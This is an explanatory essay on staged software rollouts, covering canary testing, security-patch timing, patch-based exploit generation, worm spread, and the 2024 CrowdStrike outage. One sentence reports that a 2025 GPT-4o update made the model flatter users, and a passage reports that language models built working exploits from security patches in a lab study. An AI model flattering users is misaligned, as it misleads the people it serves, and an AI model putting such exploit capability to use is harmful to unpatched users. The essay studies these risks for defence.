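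Suppose an update crashes every machine with a certain old printer driver, and 1% of all machines have that driver. A random canary of 300 machines has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one in 1,000 staff machines has the driver, a staff canary needs 3,000 machines for the same chance. If no staff machine has it, neither a larger staff canary nor a longer bake will reveal the fault.

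Choosing the canary at random fixes this but exposes ordinary customers to the update when it is least tested. Xia and colleagues propose a compromise called controlled rollout, which keeps the usual order of rings but runs a randomised comparison inside each one. The comparison reliably measures the update's effect on the people in that ring, but they may still differ from the people in the next. AWS partly addresses this problem by choosing a busy Region for its second ring.

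The test period can also be unrepresentative, since a canary that runs only on a Sunday won't show what happens under Monday's workload. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that when developers retrain a machine-learning model because its data have changed, the data may still be changing during the canary test, and whatever distorted them may also have damaged the new model. The paper therefore treats the length of the comparison as something to test rather than set by habit. Xia and colleagues had also found that there was no natural "optimal" time to keep an update in a ring and that the procedures in use varied widely.

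Even a large and representative canary won't reveal a fault that nobody measures. When OpenAI trialled a 2025 update to its GPT-4o model, for example, it failed to detect that the update had made the model flatter users.

### What longer stages cost a repair

The first hour of a stage is usually worth far more than the hours after it. For example, suppose the previous section's vendor (0.5% of updates faulty, $400 of harm per affected machine, a first ring of 1%) releases each update to everyone else as soon as the first ring finishes. Suppose also that 80% of faults show within an hour and another 10% by the end of the first day. The 80% and 10% are invented, but they fit the pattern at Azure, where most catastrophic faults appeared quickly.

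| Time in the first ring | Extra faults caught | Expected saving per machine | Waiting is worthwhile if delay costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | 80% | $1.58 | $1.61 per machine per hour |
| Next 23 hours | 10% | $0.20 | 0.9 cents per machine per hour |

A vendor that loses 10 cents per machine for every hour without the repair should therefore wait the first hour but not the rest of the day. The other 10% of faults would get through either way. If the slow faults were much more harmful than the fast ones, for instance by gradually corrupting data, the longer wait could still be worth it.

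Longer waits also add up across rings. With one hour between rings in the earlier four-ring schedule, the mean rollout delay is about 2.4 hours. Raising each wait to 32 hours, roughly how long it took to discover the slow Azure fault, increases the delay to about 76 hours. If only the first wait is 32 hours and the others stay at one hour, the delay is about 33 hours. The longer first wait could still be useless if the first ring is too small to contain a machine with the fault.

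For an urgent repair, it makes more sense to add machines to the first ring than to run it longer, as long as the likely faults appear soon after installation. Thirty thousand varied machines running the repair for an hour will probably reveal a crash that affects one machine in 10,000. A thousand machines running it for a week have only about a 10% chance of including one that crashes.

Faults that are slow to appear require longer monitoring, but the operator can release the repair to the remaining machines after a short stage and keep comparing results for weeks, as Gandalf's 30-day analysis does. If a problem appears late, however, every machine will already have the faulty repair, and the operator may have to leave it in place until a better one is ready.

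## Security patches and the race with attackers

Unlike other updates, a security patch can make the machines that don't have it yet less safe once it is released. The patch changes the part of the program where the hole is, so anyone who compares the old and new versions can work out roughly what was wrong. An attacker can get the patch when the first ring does, study it, and attack the later rings before it reaches them.

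The earlier break-even calculation treated h, the harm each machine suffers per hour without the fix, as outside the vendor's control, but releasing a security patch can raise it. If nobody outside the company knows about a hole, h is close to zero until the first 1% of machines get the patch. After that, the other 99% are exposed to anyone who has studied the patch. A vendor that can wait three days would probably do better to test the patch privately during that time and then release it to everyone at once. If attackers are already using the hole, three days of secrecy only give them more time, and each patched machine is one fewer that they can break into.

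### Turning a patch into an exploit

An exploit is an input or a program that takes advantage of a hole. Attackers had long built exploits by comparing the old and patched versions of a program by hand. In 2008, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues automated part of this work in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*. Many holes exist because a program accepts input that it should reject, and the patch adds the missing check. Their system found the new check and calculated an input that would fail it, and that input often triggered the hole in the old version.

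"Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible" (2008) describes a way to generate exploits by comparing the unpatched and patched versions of a program. The method produced an exploit for each of the five Microsoft programs it was tried on, in between 28 seconds and just over six minutes, including the comparison. The researchers knew of no published exploit for at least three of the holes. At that time, it took about 24 hours for 80% of the addresses that checked Windows Update for patches to do so, so whoever got a patch first could have attacked most other machines before they downloaded it.

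Errata Security's blog post *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) called Brumley and colleagues' paper overstated, because a working attack takes many steps and their system automated only one, in certain cases. This is partly right. Brumley and colleagues counted as an exploit any input that made a program do something unsafe. Some of their exploits at first only crashed the program, so an attacker who wanted control of the machine had to launch them repeatedly. But one of the others read files that a web server was supposed to protect, and another froze the whole machine, so both were already useful to an attacker.

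Language models can now do more of the work of turning a patch into an exploit. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how well models from their own company, Anthropic, could exploit N-days, which are publicly known security holes that some machines haven't patched. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the test, built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox patches. The first took just under an hour and all eight took about 12 hours. It also built 8 exploits from 21 Windows patches without the source code, at an average cost of about $2,000. Each gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Claude Opus 4.8, a public model that the researchers ran with its safeguards off, built two of the Firefox exploits and none of the Windows ones.

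These were laboratory tests by a company that sells the models. The Firefox exploits attacked the browser's JavaScript engine in isolation, not the complete browser, and the Windows flaws are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the machine. Real attackers also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Still, the slowest part of the job took hours in these tests instead of the weeks it used to take experts.

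A vendor's main concern is whether attackers will have the exploit ready before the last ring has the patch. The table uses the earlier four-ring schedule, which takes 72 hours to reach every machine.

| Exploit ready (hours after release) | Machines still waiting | Exposure caused by staging (average hours per machine) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 45 |
| 12 | 90% | 35 |
| 24 | 50% | 24 |
| 48 | 50% | 12 |
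| 72 | 0% | 0 |

If attackers need three days or more to build an exploit from the patch, this schedule exposes nobody to it, but if they need an hour, users are exposed for nearly all of the 46-hour mean rollout delay. Vendors could therefore stage security patches with little added risk when exploits took weeks. Xiao and colleagues note that the WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft's patch in 2017, and that attackers took a month or longer to exploit 16 of the 25 vulnerabilities in a 2020 analysis.

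### Keeping the patch secret until everyone has it

Brumley and colleagues suggested three remedies. One is for the vendor to disguise the patch by adding many meaningless changes to make the real one hard to find. But it is difficult to know how much disguise is enough, a better comparison tool might still find the real change, and the disguised program may run more slowly. Another is to let machines pass the patch to one another, which might spread it faster than central servers can. Machines that are switched off would still miss it, and attackers might still be quicker.

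The most promising idea was to encrypt the patch. Machines would download it over a day or so, and the vendor would then broadcast a short key that let all of them install it at the same moment. Machines that are offline when the key goes out remain a problem. People who download the patch early also have to wait to install it, which is hard to justify if a few attackers have found the hole on their own.

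Encryption solves the delay caused by limited download capacity. It helps much less when a vendor staggers a release to catch faults, because the canary machines have to decrypt the patch to test it, and an attacker with one of those machines could decrypt it too. The vendor could restrict the canary to its own staff and send everyone else the key afterwards. That would keep the patch secret during testing, but a staff canary would miss some faults that a wider one would catch.

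### Attacks that spread by themselves

Delay does the most harm when the attack is a worm, a program that breaks into a machine and then uses it to attack others. Vojnovic and Ganesh (2005), in *On the Race of Worms, Alerts and Patches*, modelled a network in which a worm and a patch spread at the same time. They found that the number of machines eventually infected grows roughly exponentially with the ratio of the infection rate to the patching rate.

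A simplified calculation shows where the exponential comes from. Let β be the number of machines that one infected machine would infect per hour if nobody had the patch. When only a share S of machines is still unpatched, the worm finds victims at the slower rate of βS. Adding up S over all the hours of the rollout gives D, the mean rollout delay, since each machine counts for exactly as long as it waits. The number of infected machines at the end is therefore about

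initial infections × e^(βD)

The formula assumes that the worm starts when the rollout does, that the patch protects healthy machines but does not cure infected ones, and that infected machines remain a small share of the total. The final number of infected machines doubles once for each of the worm's doubling times that fits into D.

Suppose ten machines are infected at the start and the number doubles every four hours. If D is 46 hours, about 29,000 machines end up infected. Releasing to the last ring at hour 36 would reduce D to 28 hours and the number of infected machines to about 1,300.

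To keep infections below 100 times the starting number, D must be shorter than about 6.6 doubling times. For a worm that doubles every ten minutes, the limit is a little over an hour, including any bake time. The Slammer worm of 2003 reached most vulnerable machines within minutes, faster than any staged rollout could patch them.

Vojnovic and Ganesh were fairly hopeful about automatic patching, provided that networks limit how fast a machine can scan for new victims. The patching rate needed to contain a worm grew only with the logarithm of the number of servers distributing the patch. The journal version, *On the race of worms, alerts, and patches* (2008), also examined the time lost in detecting the worm and producing a patch, and concluded that even a "dumb" worm, which picks its targets at random, requires very fast patching.

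When attackers break into machines one at a time, the harm grows roughly in proportion to D, as in the earlier break-even formula. A vendor therefore gains most from speeding up a rollout when a security hole would let an attack spread from machine to machine without anyone clicking on anything.

### How soon attacks begin

Estimates published in 2026 of how long attackers take to exploit a vulnerability range from minus 7 days to 80 days, because they measure different things.

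The negative figure comes from Google's security researchers, who average the time between a patch and the first known attack. This average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) concludes from this that attackers now routinely exploit holes before a patch exists. That may be true, but the average is a poor guide to how fast attackers use a patch to build an attack. It would also be −7 days if attackers exploited nine holes ten days after the patch and a tenth 160 days before its patch.

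*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports a median of 80 days between a security hole's appearance in the CVE list and the first evidence of its exploitation, down from 120 days in 2025. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks, and counted 495 holes for which such evidence first appeared in the first half of 2026. The counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) show how much the times vary.

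| First evidence of attacks | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days after | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days after | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year after | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

About 61% of the vulnerabilities in the 2026 column had been public for more than a month before anyone saw an attack. A vendor's staged rollout would normally have finished long before then, so staging made no difference to those victims. Exploits that attackers built from a patch are most likely to be in the row for 1 to 31 days. That row has nearly as many vulnerabilities for six months of 2026 as for all of 2025, which suggests that this kind of attack is getting faster or more common.

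Garrity finds the figures less alarming. About 200 of the holes published in the first half of 2026 had been attacked by 31 days after publication, close to the figures reported for 2024 and 2025. But that total includes holes that attackers were already using by the day of publication, so it can stay level even if more holes are first attacked in the month after publication.

The security company Rapid7 finds much shorter times. Its report for the third quarter of 2026 puts the average time from disclosure to attack at three days, according to the summary in Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026). But Rapid7 tracked only 43 holes, all of high or critical severity, and attackers could exploit 34 of them without a password or any action by the user. These are the holes an attacker would try first. In its annual report, Rapid7 (2026)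 also found that the median time from a hole's publication to its appearance on the US government's list of exploited holes had dropped from 8.5 to 5.0 days, though that interval depends partly on how quickly officials update the list.

All of these times are for holes that attackers exploited, and most holes are never exploited. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers disclosures up to August 2026. The group saw attacks on only about one in 431 of the holes disclosed that year, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). A vendor that could identify the dangerous holes could rush those patches and roll out the rest more slowly, in stages.

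Picking out the holes that attackers are likely to exploit is getting harder. Microsoft rates how likely attackers are to exploit each hole, and it had rated 14 of the 21 Windows holes in the Anthropic test as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview crashed Windows through 13 of those 14, and for one that Microsoft considered unlikely, it built an exploit that took full control of the system. Xiao and colleagues conclude that Microsoft calibrated its ratings to human researchers.

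A patch for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting gives them no new information, but it can reveal the flaw to others. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before a patch existed, and three more began after the patches came out. In a staged rollout of such a patch, machines in the later rings are in danger from the start, and the danger grows as more attackers learn about the flaw.

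Customers often delay installing patches for much longer than any vendor delays releasing them. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that the median time organisations take to patch rose from 32 to 43 days. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, gives a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to exploit. A mean rollout delay of 46 hours adds less than 5% to a 43-day wait. But for a browser or phone that installs updates automatically, staging can account for most of the wait.

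### Whether AI has shortened the time

Google's 2026 study has the most direct evidence that attackers are exploiting more N-days, which are holes that have already been disclosed. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that the number of exploited holes rose from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in 2026, while zero-days rose only from 8 to 11. By subtraction, N-days rose from about 2.5 a month to 7. The researchers think attackers may be using AI tools to analyse patches and announcements. The trend was less clear by the end of the period, since zero-days jumped to 22 in August.

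Attackers may not need the patch to find the hole. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found a hole before the patch was public, after he told them roughly what it was about. Open-source projects usually keep a hole under embargo while they prepare a fix, meaning the few people who know about it agree to stay quiet. If a rumour is enough to find the hole, the embargo protects users for less time, and the case for long private testing is weaker.

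Other evidence suggests that AI has so far had a limited effect. Of 1,061 holes that Garrity could attribute to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other holes. Help Net Security notes that Rapid7 found AI playing a part in attackers' operations in only 8% of the threat reports it tracked. Most of the fall in Google's average also came too early for AI to explain it. The average was already negative in 2024, while Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, could not produce even a crash from 16 of the 18 Firefox patches.

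The 1.3% and 8% figures don't show whether attackers use AI to study patches. Garrity's figure is about who found a hole, not how someone later built the exploit. Rapid7's depends on what investigators can see, and they often see an attack without learning how the exploit was written. AI has probably begun to speed up some attacks on patched holes, but data from real attacks can't yet show by how much.

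A cautious vendor would still plan around the laboratory times for its most exposed products. Assuming that attackers need only hours may mean giving up some testing unnecessarily, but a vendor that wrongly assumes they need weeks leaves most of its customers open to attack during the rollout. Rushing every patch would be a mistake, though, because attackers leave more than 99% of holes alone and some patches are faulty.

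### How distributors release security fixes

Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, stages ordinary updates but exempts security updates. Under the schedule in Ubuntu's *Phased updates*, an ordinary update goes to 10% of users at first and another 10% every six hours, so it reaches everyone after 54 hours, with a mean rollout delay of 27 hours. Before each step, a program checks for signs that the update has broken something and sets the percentage to zero if it finds any. The system was in use in October 2026, when the live list from Ubuntu (2026) showed a day-old update to a networking program at 20% of users on one Ubuntu version and 30% on another.

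Security updates are "never" phased, according to Ubuntu's *About apt upgrade and phased updates*. They have their own channel, and Canonical's *Ubuntu updates releases and repositories explained* describes how the company's security team first decides whether an update fixes a significant security issue. The exemption depends on the channel, not on what the update contains. In a forum discussion of *About apt upgrade and phased updates*, a user pointed out that some updates in the ordinary channel also mention security holes. Those fixes roll out in stages like any other update, so a fix skips the wait only if someone has classified it correctly.

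Mozilla's main delay comes before it offers Firefox users an update. Firefox is open source, and its developers put a fix into the public code before they release the browser version that contains it. For the patches in the Anthropic test, the median gap was 19 days. Mythos Preview's first exploit would have been ready 18 days before the repaired browser came out, when attackers could read the fix but ordinary users couldn't install it. Mozilla has since moved its small releases from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule, and it issues a separate release if a fix can't wait. Shortening the gap helps everyone, while a faster rollout would remove only a small part of the exposure.

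Microsoft keeps most Windows fixes private until the second Tuesday of the month and then publishes them together. A fix that misses that date by a day can wait four weeks, but attackers can't study it during that time. For the most critical security holes and those already under attack, Microsoft releases a patch outside the schedule or uses a hotpatch, which doesn't need a restart.

After a patch is published, customers install it in stages, using their own rings of devices. Xiao and colleagues cite Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for automating this, as an example of fairly quick practice. It typically offers a patch to 90% of a customer's devices after seven days and forces a restart on day 11. Attackers can download the same patch on the first day. A 2026 directive from CISA, the agency responsible for US federal agencies' cybersecurity, calls for those agencies to patch within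 as little as three days when a vulnerability is especially dangerous, for example because attackers are already using it.

Of the three, Ubuntu's rule addresses the danger best, because it removes the stages as soon as the fix becomes public. But a faulty security update then reaches every machine that requests it. Ubuntu can accept this risk more easily than many vendors because its security updates usually add a small repair to the existing version instead of replacing it with a new one, so less can go wrong.

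### Separating repairs from new features

A vendor can treat the two kinds of update differently only if it ships them separately. If a security fix arrives in the same package as a redesigned menu, it has to wait for the menu to pass its bakes, and customers who dislike the redesign may put off both. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers of products that contain software to provide security updates separately from updates that change what the product does, where technically feasible. Most of the Act's obligations apply from December 2027.

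Separating the fix from feature changes lowers q, the probability in the earlier formula that the update is faulty, because a small change usually has fewer ways to fail. The vendor can then justify a much shorter wait for the fix and keep the long schedule for features.

Shipping repairs separately from features also helps attackers, because an update that contains only one repair gives them very little code to search, whereas a large release hides the repair among thousands of other changes. The large release provides the disguise that Brumley and colleagues proposed, with no extra work for the vendor. Judging by the speed of recent models, that disguise would delay a capable attacker by hours at most, so it is worth giving up for a fix that can go out days earlier. The vendor may also have more combinations to support, because some customers will take every repair and refuse the features.

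The Act also requires manufacturers to publish details of a vulnerability once they have released a fix. In justified cases, they may withhold the details until users have had a chance to install the fix. That exception suits a staged rollout, though it doesn't prevent anyone from comparing the patched and unpatched versions.

### Waiting periods for packages

The dependency cooldowns described earlier raise the same problem from the user's side. If a project waits a week before accepting a new package version and that version repairs a hole, the project stays vulnerable for the week in which, by Rapid7's count, 71% of the attacks on severe holes begin. (Rapid7's holes aren't mainly in open-source packages, so the percentage is only a rough guide.)

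Tools therefore exempt security updates from the wait. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, applies the cooldown only to routine new versions. When GitHub's database lists a vulnerability in a package, Dependabot proposes the fixed version without waiting. The package manager pnpm instead lets users name packages that may skip the wait, which is simpler but exempts every release of those packages, including bad ones.

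An attacker who has taken over a popular package would gain a lot from an exemption that lets security fixes skip the wait, because the malicious version would reach projects before scanners had finished examining it. How easily the attacker can get the exemption depends on who decides that a release is a security fix. If the tool relies on the package's own release notes, the attacker only has to write "urgent security fix" in them. People who see those words may also override the wait by hand, even if the tool doesn't exempt the release.

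An exemption that depends on an outside database is harder to abuse, because the attacker has to get a false report past the people who review entries. But an attacker who controls a package could wait for a real vulnerability to turn up, or report one they have found, and then publish a version that fixes it and also contains malicious code. The database entry would be accurate, and the tool would recommend the malicious version immediately. Reviewers would have to read the new code to catch this, which is feasible for a twenty-line fix but much less so for one that arrives with a month of other changes.

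Relying on a database also delays some genuine security fixes. Maintainers sometimes repair a vulnerability without reporting it, perhaps because they don't realise it is a security problem. The database then has no entry for it, so the fix waits the week with the routine releases, as a security fix does when it goes into Ubuntu's ordinary channel. Attackers who read the code changes may still recognise the vulnerability.

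## Antivirus and endpoint protection updates

Antivirus software needs two kinds of update: one replaces the program itself, and the other, called a content update, changes what the program looks for without changing its code. A content update may contain the fingerprint of a new virus or a rule that describes how a new kind of attack behaves. Many organisations use a broader kind of product, endpoint protection, which also records activity on each computer and searches it for signs of an intruder. Endpoint protection also depends on content updates.

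A content update is usually a forward fix, so a machine in a late ring lacks the new protection until the update arrives. This is a good reason to send content to everyone at once. CrowdStrike did so until 2024, when one of its updates crashed millions of computers.

### Staged code, unstaged content

CrowdStrike's Falcon product runs a program called a sensor on each machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes a staged release of new sensor versions, first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else. Customers could keep some or all of their machines one or two versions behind the latest. A support page from Mount Holyoke College says that one version behind is the default, so a machine's sensor is usually not much more than 30 days old.

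Content updates went out very differently. CrowdStrike's engineers write detection rules by filling in the fields of a template already in the sensor, so they can add a rule without changing the sensor's code. An automatic checker, the Content Validator, examined each new rule. The rules then went to customers' machines in small data files, which the sensor saved to disk and read.

In *Testimony of Adam Meyers*, Meyers (2024), a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, told the U.S. House of Representatives that the company updated its code less often than its rules, which it sent out rapidly to keep up with threats. In answer to questions, he said CrowdStrike released 10 to 12 content updates a day and sent each one to all customers "in one session". He said the company hadn't treated these updates as code because they contained only configuration information.

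A customer who stayed two versions behind out of caution therefore still got every new rule immediately.

Long stages are also awkward because updates are so frequent. If each update took 24 hours to pass through the rings, 10 to 12 would be in progress at once. When machines began to crash, engineers would first have to work out which update was responsible, as Azure's engineers do with their overlapping rollouts. With a three-hour schedule, only one or two would be in progress.

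Some vendors were already staging content. Representative Swalwell told the hearing that Symantec, another security company, began releasing updates incrementally after a faulty one crashed Windows machines in 2007. Microsoft was staging its own daily antivirus content by August 2024. Meyers said he didn't believe treating content as code was an industry standard, which may be true, but it was clearly possible.

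### The outage of 19 July 2024

The fault began in the sensor's code in February 2024, when CrowdStrike released a version with a new template for detecting attacks that misuse named pipes, which programs on the same Windows computer use to exchange data. The template defined 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

The staged release of that version didn't reveal the mismatch, because nothing yet used the 21st field. In the tests, and in the first four rules that CrowdStrike sent out in March and April, the field contained a wildcard. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up a value for that field, and the fault stayed dormant for nearly five months.

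At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules for the same template, and one of them required a particular value in the 21st field. The Content Validator passed that rule because it checked rules against the definition, which did have 21 fields. The next time Windows notified the sensor of this kind of activity, the sensor tried to read the 21st entry in a list of 20. The sensor ran partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error like this stops the whole computer.

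CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million Windows machines had crashed, according to statements at the hearing. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled procedures, and some emergency call centres stopped working.

Almost any staging would have helped. CrowdStrike had relied on its validator, a stress test from March and the success of the earlier rules, but it hadn't run the new rule in a working sensor. A single test machine is enough to reveal a fault that crashes nearly every machine that installs it, so a few of the company's own computers would probably have shown the problem within minutes. The outage is therefore a strong argument for having a first ring, but not much of an argument for holding updates there for long.

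A machine that crashes every time it starts can't send an error report, so an operator who only counts error reports might think the canary machines are healthy. The operator also has to notice when machines stop checking in.

The outage also shows why staging only the code isn't enough. A new rule can make the sensor run instructions that no earlier rule has used, so a sensor that has worked for months may still fail when it reads the next file. This update also wasn't obviously urgent. CrowdStrike says it was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, which seems less pressing than blocking an attack already under way.

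### Why the reversal didn't repair the crashed machines

The reversal at 05:27 protected machines that hadn't yet received the bad file, including any that were switched off during those 78 minutes. It did little for machines that had already crashed, because the bad file was on their disks and the sensor's kernel driver loads early in start-up to catch malware that runs before other programs. When restarted, these machines usually crashed again before they could download the correction.

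At first, someone had to go to each machine, restart it, delete the file and let it start normally. CrowdStrike then produced a USB drive that deleted the file automatically, but someone still had to plug it in. On 22 July the company introduced a method that didn't need anyone at the machine, and Meyers said most of the recovery came after that. Representative Ezell of Mississippi pointed out that in rural areas it could take days just to find the right technician.

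CrowdStrike reported that by the afternoon of 29 July, the number of its Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was close to complete. But the figure doesn't show how long a typical machine was out of use, which matters more for estimating the harm.

Repairing machines by hand takes longer when more of them are broken, but the earlier arithmetic assumed that the time to find and build a repair didn't depend on that number. Suppose each machine takes a technician 15 minutes. Repairing 8.5 million machines would take about 2.1 million hours of work. If a first ring had limited the damage to 1% of them, the work would have taken about 21,000 hours, and the owners of those machines would probably have waited much less for help. Staging the original update can therefore shorten the correction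 as well as limit the damage, if the repair doesn't have to wait in the same rings.

CrowdStrike could make some of its later repairs much faster than others. It changed the Content Validator on its own systems to reject any rule with something other than a wildcard in the 21st field. This prevented the same crash without any change to customers' machines. Adding the missing safety check to the sensor took until August because it had to reach customers as a new version of the program.

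### CrowdStrike's new rings

CrowdStrike now releases content updates in stages, called rings. An update goes first to the company's own machines, then to customers who have chosen early access, and then becomes generally available. Each stage includes a "bake", a waiting period in which faults can show up. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes an automated system that runs these releases and a dashboard where customers can follow them.

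Customers can add their own delay. CrowdStrike's *default_content_update_policy*, a technical guide to the settings, lets them choose early access, general availability, or general availability plus a wait of up to 72 hours. They can set a different schedule for each of four categories of content, and they can pause three of the four. They can't pause the fourth, which CrowdStrike calls system critical, but they can pin it to a fixed version, which has much the same effect. (One category has the name "rapid response" but covers only lists of things to allow or block. CrowdStrike's reports on the outage used "Rapid Response Content" more broadly, for the kind of content that caused it.)

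The customer's delay begins after CrowdStrike's own rollout rings finish, so a customer who chooses 72 hours waits longer than that in total. The guide doesn't include how long those rings take.

Meyers suggested early access for test machines and general availability for most others. Customers could then hold updates back for longer on critical systems, at the risk of missing the latest information about threats. This makes sense for an ordinary bad update, because a company's own test machines resemble its other machines more closely than CrowdStrike's test machines do. It works less well in an emergency. When a member of Congress asked whether CrowdStrike could override a customer's delay for a very serious threat, Meyers said no. A hospital that can't risk a crash on its most important servers probably can't risk an attack on them either, but if it delays their updates by 72 hours, it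 will get protection against a fast-moving attack three days after everyone else.

A customer can limit this risk by delaying updates only on the machines where a crash would be worst, and by assigning someone to shorten the delay when a serious attack begins. But the second measure depends on that person being available, and attacks can begin outside working hours.

CrowdStrike and Microsoft have also tried to make future repairs less dependent on technicians. CrowdStrike's sensor can now detect that a machine is crashing repeatedly and switch it to a safe mode. Microsoft built Quick Machine Recovery, which delivers repairs through the separate recovery system that Windows opens when it can't start. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) described plans to make it generally available that summer, switched on by default for the Home edition. Administrators have to enable it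 on the Pro and Enterprise editions, so a company that hasn't done so could still need technicians to repair each machine in person.

Automatic recovery lowers H, the harm that a faulty update does to each machine. If a crash disables a machine for ten minutes instead of three days, a vendor can justify much shorter stages.

### Microsoft's requirements for security vendors

Microsoft can use its partnership programme, the Microsoft Virus Initiative, to set conditions for companies that make Windows security products. It met several of these companies in September 2024. Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024) says that the participants made no decisions at the meeting, but that the outage had shown vendors' responsibility for both resilience and "agile, adaptive protection". Vendors evidently had to avoid crashing machines while still responding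 quickly to attacks.

Two months later, Microsoft (2024) announced that all security product updates must be gradual, use rings and include monitoring. This covers content as well as code. By June 2025 the programme required these measures, along with tests of how each vendor would respond to an incident. CrowdStrike said that it met all the requirements, and the Finnish company WithSecure said that it had improved its release practices to help meet them. According to CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors*, Microsoft's David Weston said that one reason for the rings is to guard against "false assumptions" about such things as location and hardware.

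Microsoft's announcements don't set a minimum length for a ring, so a vendor could comply whether it releases a rule over one hour or two days. This seems right, since an urgent rule shouldn't have to wait as long as a routine one. But it also means that a customer can't tell from a vendor's membership how quickly protection will arrive, or how long the vendor watches each ring for problems.

Microsoft is also trying to move security products out of the kernel. In 2025 it planned a private test of a system that would let these products run in user mode, like ordinary applications. If a program in user mode crashes, Windows normally keeps running, and the machine can still download a correction.

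CrowdStrike is cautious about giving up kernel access. Meyers told the House that a security product needs this access to see everything on the machine, block attacks and stop an intruder from switching the product off. In 2025 the company said it would move functions to user mode when Microsoft's alternatives worked at least as well. Intruders do try to disable security software, but preventing this doesn't require every part of the product to run in the kernel. Microsoft's antivirus product, Defender, already runs some parts in the kernel and others in user mode.

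### How Defender stages its updates

Microsoft's *Use safe deployment practices to safeguard and manage your environment* describes two release paths for Defender. Updates to the program and its drivers, some of which run in the kernel, come out monthly. Microsoft tests them for weeks and releases them first to millions of its internal devices. Updates to security intelligence, Microsoft's name for content, can come out several times a day, and they affect only parts of Defender that run in user mode.

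Weber (2024), in *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint’s Safe Deployment Practices*, says that it is "not possible" to send the daily updates through the monthly process, because customers need them too often. Microsoft still stages them on a shorter schedule, first to internal devices, then to early-access customers, then gradually to everyone else. It accepts the shorter test but keeps these updates out of the kernel, which reduces the risk that a faulty one will crash the whole machine.

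Organisations can divide their own machines in a similar way. Microsoft suggests putting about 10% of them in the Staged channel, which gets updates earlier, and important production systems in the Broad channel, which gets them at the end of each cycle. According to a Microsoft deployment guide, the Broad channel leaves three hours to notice a false positive (a harmless file that the antivirus treats as harmful) before the update reaches production machines. If 10% of machines get the update at once and 90% get it three hours later, the average extra wait is 2.7 hours, compared with 46 hours in the earlier four-ring example.

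Three hours during the working day is enough to catch a rule that breaks a common program, but it may not be enough to catch one that breaks payroll software used only at the end of the month. The three hours also help only if someone is watching the test machines, and nobody may be watching if the update arrives at 2 a.m.

Microsoft has also separated some urgent changes from slower ones. *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint EDR Updates are now Separate* describes how the company stopped tying updates for Defender's detection and response component to the monthly Windows security updates, so that new protection could arrive sooner.

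A content update can cause harm even when it runs in user mode. In April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee released a signature file that wrongly identified svchost.exe, an essential part of Windows, as a virus. On many Windows XP machines the antivirus removed or blocked the file, and the machines restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection. McAfee issued a corrected signature file the same day, but machines without a network connection couldn't download it, so technicians had to repair many computers by hand.

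McAfee's antivirus worked as designed, but it acted on a faulty signature. Any product that can delete or block files can disable a computer this way, wherever its code runs. A vendor can reduce the risk by listing system files that the product must never remove, but the list won't include every program that customers depend on. Content that makes a product delete or block something therefore needs a first ring more than content that only makes it record or report.

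### How long customers should wait

Palo Alto Networks' *Best Practices for Content Updates* suggests that customers whose first priority is stopping attacks set their firewalls to wait 6 to 12 hours before installing new content. For customers who can't tolerate any downtime, it suggests waiting up to 48 hours. The advice is for firewalls running a software version that the company no longer supports, but users of antivirus software face the same choice.

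| Product and update | Wait that the vendor suggests or allows |
|---|---|
| Defender, daily content, Broad channel | 3 hours to notice a false positive |
| Palo Alto Networks, content, security first | 6 to 12 hours |
| Palo Alto Networks, content, availability first | up to 48 hours |
| Defender, engine and platform, critical machines | 48 hours |
| CrowdStrike, content, general availability | 0 to 72 hours, as the customer chooses |

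Palo Alto Networks tells even customers who put security first to wait, which suggests that it takes the risk of a bad update seriously. Its reason is that the content will have been working at other customers during the wait. This approach has the same problem as dependency cooldowns, since somebody has to install the update first. Palo Alto Networks partly addresses this by advising each customer to update less important locations, such as small satellite offices, before sites that run critical applications.

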